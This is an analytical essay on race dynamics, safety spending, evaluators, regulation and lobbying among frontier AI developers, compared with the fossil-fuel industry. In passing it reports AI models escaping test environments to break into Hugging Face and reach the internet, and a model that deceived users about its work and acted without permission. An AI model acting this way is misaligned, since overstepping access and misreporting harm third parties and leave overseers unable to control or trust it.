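According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel call this a market failure because the gravest risks fall mostly on people other than the developers. Gan's model of developers in a race used an assumed ratio of ten to one, which is at the bottom of this range.

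The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending depends heavily on what counts as safety. A company that spends $10 billion on capabilities and $100 million on alignment research has a ratio of 100 to one. If it spends another $400 million on monitoring its models and counts that as safety, the ratio falls to 20 to one. Monitoring can be a large expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Training a coding assistant to report its work honestly could count as either safety or capabilities spending, because customers will pay for it.

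A lopsided ratio also doesn't prove that competition is to blame, or even that safety spending is too low. Carmakers spend far more on building cars than on crash tests. A broken spending promise is more informative. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team the next year, and former staff said the team had never received anything like that share. The Decoder also noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023.

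### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have also given up sales for safety. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

General customers waited about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. This model was of the same class but had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic lost some revenue during the wait, but also showed large companies and future investors how capable its technology was. Rivals adopted the practice, at least in part. By August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

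Anthropic could probably delay without losing its lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. In the theoretical model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team with a comfortable lead can take precautions without losing the race. So the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were one week behind.

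### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. On 18 August it announced that it had taken a two-week pause from reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said tightening security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

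Anthropic did not follow, maintaining that the safeguards described in a 186-page report it had published days earlier made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios observed that neither was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a good sign. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called it "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight.

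OpenAI stopped again a month later. On 20 September a research model exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has not said how much the 11-day halt cost. As a rough illustration, if a developer paid $10 billion a year for the computers it used in frontier training, leaving them idle for 11 days would waste about $300 million. The developer could use some of the computers for other work, but it would also lose time to its competitors.

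During this second pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had deceived users about what it had or hadn't done more often than its predecessor, and sometimes went ahead without permission. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

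Withholding this model is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than it may appear, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was normal business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Competition for customers can prevent this kind of fault, but it gives a company less reason to stop an experimental model from breaking into someone else's computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

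In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new models in its top two classes until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another rival caught up. He thought Anthropic's lead allowed it to do this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were still slowing its releases. These requirements include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage.

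### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can inform the public and help companies trust one another's safety claims. On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. METR could examine that evidence and publish its conclusions.

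Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

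OpenAI followed within about a month. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

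The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced some unwelcome findings. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up. The redactions may be a sensible precaution, but they prevent outsiders from checking much of the evidence about how fast AI is advancing.

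The companies still choose their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangements. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Evaluators also don't make a company slow down. They would be more useful if companies had agreed on a limit and needed someone to check that everyone kept to it.

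### Calls for a common pace

Many people in the AI industry have described their situation as a collective-action problem. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for a way for companies to slow down together, which no single company could provide.

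On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of frontier models until safety measures could keep up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, and in November proposed legislation to slow the most dangerous steps.

OpenAI has also used the language of economics, arguing that international standards could help solve collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards whether or not governments helped. Mowshowitz reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

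AI executives' calls for a common slowdown take little effort and may help a company's reputation, so they don't prove that any executive would accept a binding limit. They are still more informative than a promise of good behaviour, because an executive who asks for a common slowdown implies that acting alone is not enough. A company that publicly supports a limit will also find it harder to fight that limit later. So far, the calls have not led to an agreed pace.

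### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The accord includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their new evaluators to it.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. In December the White House set deadlines for some of those promises. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies are supposed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

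Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has broken a promise. Each company can also now expect its main American rivals to do roughly the same, which makes paying for audits less of a disadvantage. This does much less to reduce the disadvantage of developing models slowly, because a company can meet every deadline while training its next model as fast as it likes.

### The critics and the companies' answers

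On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it had dropped its commitment to pause in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who wanted AI to advance faster.

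Anthropic had already argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it told Axios in August that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. Its argument is strongest if Anthropic does better safety work than whoever would replace it and doesn't speed up the other companies much. It plausibly does better safety work, but it is doubtful that it has little effect on the others' speed, since every new Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release something better.

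OpenAI faces a similar accusation in court. ITPro reported that California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI can point to its pauses and the cancelled model as evidence that it now slows down when necessary. Both accounts may be partly true, because the pauses came after serious failures.

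### How much of this competition explains

A monopolist might also skimp on safety to save money, so cost alone can explain low spending and short reviews. We can be more confident that competition matters when a company's decision depends on what its rivals do and would make little sense without them. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival releases a risky model. Anthropic justified dropping its pause by pointing to what other developers would do in the meantime, and it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping them.

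Ideology can strengthen the effect of competition. Executives who believe their company is the most responsible have a reason to stay ahead even if they don't care about profit, and they would have less reason to hurry if nobody else were racing.

Restraint also has several explanations. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, and several of its senior safety staff had already gone. Competition for scarce researchers can therefore make a company more cautious, even as competition for customers and investors pushes it to hurry. Some apparently voluntary restraint may also be legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

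National rivalry is harder to separate from competition between companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), included races between states as well as between companies in its definition of competitive dynamics. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. In the experts' opinion, competitive dynamics had a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continued as before, and less than 10% if they took practical precautions. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so most such outcomes would fall far short of extinction.

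The Trump administration has described AI as a race that America must win, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that fear of losing ground to China discourages policymakers from regulating. That fear helps explain why the United States has no common rule on the pace of development. It explains less well why OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model this month instead of next, because each company's closest rivals are American. A US rule could therefore slow the companies that are competing most directly, though American officials would still have to decide how much of the country's lead over China they were willing to give up.

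## How AI companies' lobbying compares with the oil industry's

AI companies lobby the officials who would write a common rule for their industry, much as fossil-fuel companies lobbied Congress over the Waxman-Markey bill. But AI developers still spend far less on lobbying than the oil and gas industry does. They also oppose one another in public, and some ask for binding limits on their own business.

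### Federal lobbying

Anthropic reported spending $5.64 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI reported $3.75 million. Both companies set a record in the first quarter (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*) and broke it in each of the next two. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia $2.15 million. Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than those three combined (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

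*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, higher than the $5.79 million that the companies' own disclosures add up to. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those methods don't explain it, because they affect the number in each disclosure but not the sum of the three. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which would count some money twice because a company's own total should already include those fees. Although the exact total is less clear than the growth, by POGO's count the three companies spent 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

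The oil and gas industry spent over $153 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets (2025), a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. At their 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would together spend about $12.5 million in a year, or a twelfth as much. But this compares two companies with a whole industry in a different year. The American Petroleum Institute alone spent just under $4 million in the first half of 2025, close to the $3.5 million Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026.

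Broader counts of AI lobbying, by contrast, can include too much. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, nearly as much as the oil industry's total lobbying spending. That count is based on topic, so it can include clients in any industry. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, but companies such as Meta and Microsoft also lobby on many other issues, including taxes and privacy.

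Spending is also a poor measure of influence. Oil and gas companies spent about $71 million in the first half of 2025, slightly below their 2024 pace, while the government granted much of what they wanted. In Inside Climate News' *The Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (2025), Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen explained that companies don't need to spend as much when the White House already agrees with them. The main clean-power association outspent every oil and gas trade association in the same six months. Congress still phased out wind and solar tax credits, though the association says its lobbying prevented something worse.

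In the European Union, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta spent the most, at about €10 million. Campaigners had earlier found that the five largest investor-owned oil and gas companies and their lobby groups spent €251 million from 2010 to 2018, or about €28 million a year. The digital figure covers hundreds of companies and groups, including many that don't develop AI, so it can't show that AI developers outspend oil companies in Brussels.

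### Election spending

Most of the AI industry's political money went into elections in 2026. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on regulation. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules, and its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, by the time Scripps News examined the records for *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's contribution was about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying from January to September.

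Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

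The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. Many OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bills, won a seat with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor, who later supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

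Public opinion limited what the money could achieve. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. But AI did not yet rank high among the issues that decided people's votes, which leaves lobbyists more room to influence policy after the election.

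Estimates of the oil industry's election spending vary even more than estimates of its lobbying. Follow the Oil and Gas Money Project's *The money behind the ads* (2026) counts $179 million in donations from more than 280 companies, including some electric utilities, and their owners and staff. Nearly all of it supported Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *Energy & climate* (2026) counts $2.6 million because it covers only direct gifts to campaigns from a few oil companies' political committees. The AI networks' combined $117 million falls between these figures, but over half of it supported candidates who wanted more regulation, and the oil industry's election spending shows no similar split.

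### The campaign against SB 1047

The first big test of AI companies' attitude to a binding rule was Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

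OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called that false because the criminal penalty in the draft was for lying to the state about safety. The legislature later removed that penalty.

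Anthropic first asked legislators to change the bill so that the state would punish developers for the harm they caused rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand, and to drop a proposed new agency. Legislators accepted much of this, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

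We can't tell from the veto alone how much the lobbying mattered, because Newsom also heard objections from academics and members of Congress who had no AI company to protect. The next year he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require outside audits or create the liability in SB 1047. Oil and gas companies are also fighting liability in California, where they spent over $17 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, much of it against bills that would impose new costs and liabilities on them, according to campaigners' figures in Grist (2026).

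### Overriding state laws

After SB 1047, much of the industry tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. Congress can do this by passing a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have opposed state-level AI rules, arguing that differing state laws make compliance difficult. The news site NOTUS reported that two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties objected. That December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same laws.

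A single national standard has advantages. A developer sells the same model in every state, and 50 sets of rules would burden a small company more than a large one. A federal limit would also apply nationwide, while a state can bind only companies that do business there. A national standard becomes a problem if Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", WYSU (2026) reported.

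Like the campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, Leading the Future appeals to fears about foreign competition. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the group said New York's bill would "open the door for China" to win the race for AI leadership. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for one federal rule that would override the states. The oil industry is similarly asking Congress to block state climate lawsuits. Either industry could defend a strong federal rule as a fair trade for fewer state ones, but so far neither has had to make that trade.

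### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had special workshops with the drafters, while most other groups had fewer chances to take part. Developers know more than outsiders about how their models work, which is a good reason to consult them but also gives them an advantage in negotiations.

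The result was mixed for industry. The final code asks developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, use outside evaluators and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went well beyond the Act. But an early draft had required every such developer to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the drafters later moved that risk to a list for possible consideration. The four risks that developers still had to assess were help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

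### The child-safety coalition

Like the Global Climate Coalition, OpenAI has sought outsiders to promote its message, in a campaign over children's use of AI. According to organisers whose accounts the news site Futurism summarised, a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse policies without telling them that OpenAI was behind the group. The policies closely resembled a California proposal that OpenAI had backed. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out.

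OpenAI (2026) had disclosed the sponsorship in an official California filing that January, which listed the group under a name that included the words "sponsored by OpenAI". A reporter or a suspicious recipient could have found this, but someone reading an email from a parents' coalition had little reason to search for it. The campaign misled people about who was asking, whereas manufactured doubt about warming also misled them about the danger. The campaign is also a single case, while the Global Climate Coalition operated for more than a decade.

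### Why AI companies warn about their own products

In the 1990s Exxon's chief executive dismissed climate models as speculation, while in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a law to restrain companies like Anthropic. This is the largest difference between the two industries, and observers give incompatible explanations for it.

The warnings may be sincere, and some of them predate the profits. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Asking for regulation may also be good business, even for a company that expects to profit from AI, because firms can gain from a limit that none would adopt alone, as in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to Infobae, OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. Companies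 would need something like this to coordinate on safety, but it could also help them collude on other things.

A company risks little by supporting regulation in general, so its position on particular rules is better evidence. OpenAI's record is mixed at best. In 2022 it lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the next year. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In June 2026 OpenAI backed an executive order that lets companies volunteer their models for government cybersecurity tests before release, according to the watchdog Revolving Door Project (2026).

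Critics on the right suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. A rule with high fixed costs can protect a big company from small ones. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take up 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. The large company might gladly pay if the rule drove the small one out of business. Even if the critics are right, executives may be sincere about the danger, since a rule can both reduce a real risk and protect their market.

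Critics on the left often argue instead that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his account, AI executives promoted distant dangers while European politicians were working on discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk didn't mention societal collapse, but by September 2023 its president was repeating the companies' warning about extinction and praising voluntary American rules. Executives who signed a call that year for a moratorium on new models kept building them.

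This sequence of events is weak evidence of a strategy. Many academics with no AI company to protect signed the same warnings, and the AI Act still became law in 2024 with rules on discrimination and deepfakes. Attention to severe risks also led to more duties for the largest developers. Kayser-Bril's argument fits the code of practice better, because discrimination moved down the list while loss of control stayed on it. His claim that the warnings rest more on films than on facts is less plausible now that AI models have broken into real companies' systems.

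### Two proposals from Anthropic

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already under consideration. The bill didn't require evaluators to hold a licence, so a developer might be able to choose a lenient one. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove for a danger nobody has seen before. A 1% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe over the next decade would be alarming, but a judge might reasonably decide that the catastrophe wasn't imminent.

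The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the clause. The scope of the new wording matters for the distraction argument. A clause that displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk would do little to protect companies from claims about present harms. But if it also displaced laws on chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring, warnings about catastrophe would be helping companies avoid rules on harms that have already occurred.

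In November, Amodei proposed more regulation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

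Parts of the plan favour Anthropic. The company already has METR's staff in its offices, so it could comply with a rule requiring evaluators more easily than a rival without them. OpenAI has made similar arrangements, so other developers would have more to change. But the plan targets frontier developers, not the small companies that regulatory capture usually keeps out of a market.

The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. If a developer would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, and needed each one to build the next, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to about eight months and slow progress by a quarter. A 90-day wait would slow it by a third. The leading developer would have to wait first, and couldn't immediately use its best model to extend its lead. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, so the company would be giving up something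 valuable. It might still gain overall if the wait also stopped OpenAI from overtaking it, as the race models predict.

Sincerity therefore explains Amodei's plan better than it explains the October bill, which fits the older pattern of companies offering a mild rule in place of a stricter one. The same company made both proposals within about a month. An essay isn't binding, so it would be better evidence if Anthropic's lobbyists supported the waiting period in an actual bill and kept supporting it when legislators made it stricter.

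### How much of the fossil-fuel pattern has appeared

| Feature of the fossil-fuel record | AI companies so far |
|---|---|
| Lobbying against binding rules | Present, though developers disagree |
| Seeking federal law to override states | Present |
| Using groups that seem independent | Present in at least one case |
| A largely united front in elections | Absent |
| Leading companies denying the main danger | Largely absent at the frontier developers that warn of it |
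| Internal findings that contradict public statements | Not yet knowable |
| Measured effect of lobbying on legislation | Not yet knowable |

Oil companies lobbied together for years before they split, and the AI industry's current divisions could also shift as companies' interests change. A developer that now supports a rule that would slow its rivals might oppose it once it has more revenue to lose.

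Exxon's internal warnings took nearly 40 years to become public. Outsiders can't yet compare AI companies' public warnings with everything the companies' own researchers have told them. Resident evaluators, or lawsuits that force companies to hand over documents, may shorten the delay for AI companies.

Economists may learn about the effect of lobbying sooner. If Congress seriously considers a binding AI bill and people bet on its chances, researchers could apply Meng and Rode's method to Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic, whose shares are all publicly traded (Anthropic's since November). They could estimate how much each company stands to lose from the bill and compare those losses with what the companies say and spend.

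## Where the climate case carries over to AI and where it does not

The table compares climate change and advanced AI on nine features that affect how easily companies or governments can prevent a shared harm. The last column shows whether each feature makes prevention easier or harder for AI than for climate change.

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Prevention is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the harm | Scientists have measured it | Experts disagree widely | Harder |
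| Speed of arrival | Decades to centuries | Possibly years | Harder |
| Pattern | Builds up with every tonne | Small harms build up, but a catastrophe could strike once | Harder |
| Identifying the source | Difficult, because CO2 mixes | Often possible from a developer's records | Easier |
| Number of producers | Dozens of large ones, billions of users | A handful at the frontier | Easier, for now |
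| Owners' share of the harm | Small and mostly late | Complete in an extinction, small otherwise | Slightly easier |
| Safer substitute | Increasingly cheap | None yet for the most capable models | Harder |
| Industry's attitude | Decades of public doubt | Several leading developers warn of the danger | Easier |
| What states gain from racing | Revenue and cheap energy, but no prize for being first | Perhaps a lasting military and economic lead | Much harder |

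Counting the rows wouldn't settle much, since a large enough prize for being first could outweigh several of the features that help.

### A measured harm and a disputed one

Climate science is based on measurements. Forster reports that the Earth's energy imbalance, or how much faster the planet gains heat than loses it, has more than doubled since 1976–1995.

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50%, but they had chosen to attend. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called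 claims of an existential threat "complete B.S." The break-ins of 2026 show that models can do serious things their developers didn't intend, but they provide little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

This disagreement makes a rule easier to oppose. Oil companies had to pay for doubt that most climate scientists didn't share, whereas a company fighting an AI rule can quote sincere and distinguished researchers. Perlo replies that governments needn't wait for agreement. They held their first annual climate summit in 1995, six years before the date by which he considers the scientific consensus extremely strong. That is a fair precedent for starting negotiations early, though emissions still rose.

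### Less time for rules and for learning

The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and governments needed 21 climate summits to reach the Paris Agreement. If an AI treaty took 13 years from 2023, when many AI researchers and executives signed a public warning about extinction, it would arrive in 2036. In February 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, according to *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*.

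Such dates are very uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of AI that could do most jobs. Experts also disagree. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

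When a harm builds up gradually, people can see whether their efforts to reduce it are working. Suppose instead that five AI developers each run an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 41%, and it falls to 34% if one of them stops. That reduction is worthwhile, but nobody could observe it. If no catastrophe followed, the public wouldn't know whether the reason was restraint or luck.

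People who study past disasters disagree about how much a smaller accident would help to bring about rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that lasting international rules usually follow a failure, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, points out that Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods led to no response in proportion to the problem. One likely reason for the difference is that a reactor has an operator to blame and a flood doesn't. An AI accident would usually be more like a reactor accident, so it might well produce rules, provided that people could survive the first bad one.

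### Few producers, but perhaps not for long

*Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people who emit CO2 with the handful of laboratories and one or two dozen states that matter for AI. This overstates the difference a little, because 32 companies produce the fuel and cement behind over half of the world's fossil CO2. But AI is still much closer to the highly concentrated CFC industry than to fossil fuels.

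Two governments might be enough to start an AI agreement, whereas a few oil producers can block a climate summit that decides by consensus. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose executive council would at first consist of the United States and China (*Summary*, 2026). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and regulate clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

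The advantage of having few producers may not last. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a $1 billion model would cost about $37 million after three years, and many more organisations could afford one. Finke (2026) also warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a fixed limit on computing power wouldn't freeze AI's abilities, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. Governments would have to tighten the limit regularly or find something better to limit.

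### Substitutes and warnings

The ozone treaty also succeeded because companies could develop substitute chemicals. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power has become cheaper than coal. This seems too pessimistic for chatbots that invent facts, since customers prefer reliable ones. It is more plausible for the most capable systems, because the safer choice may be to wait, which isn't a product a company can sell.

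A good substitute can create a new danger. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but some of them warm the planet thousands of times as much per molecule as CO2 does, as Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains. Governments later had to amend the ozone treaty to limit them too. Similarly, a method that made AI models behave well in tests could hide a different fault.

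Because AI developers have warned of the danger themselves, the public doesn't need a long argument over whether the industry knew. But the warnings haven't yet made catastrophe the public's main concern about AI. In an Anthropic survey cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI that goes rogue. The companies' owners would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason to prevent one, but this helps only a little because their lives are such a small part of what the world would lose.

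### What states gain from racing

The race to be first in AI has no close counterpart in oil. Saudi Arabia doesn't gain a permanent advantage over Russia by pumping a barrel a month earlier. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States and China are competing for AI that could give the winner an advantage its rivals could never match. They add that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept outside inspection of its models' weights.

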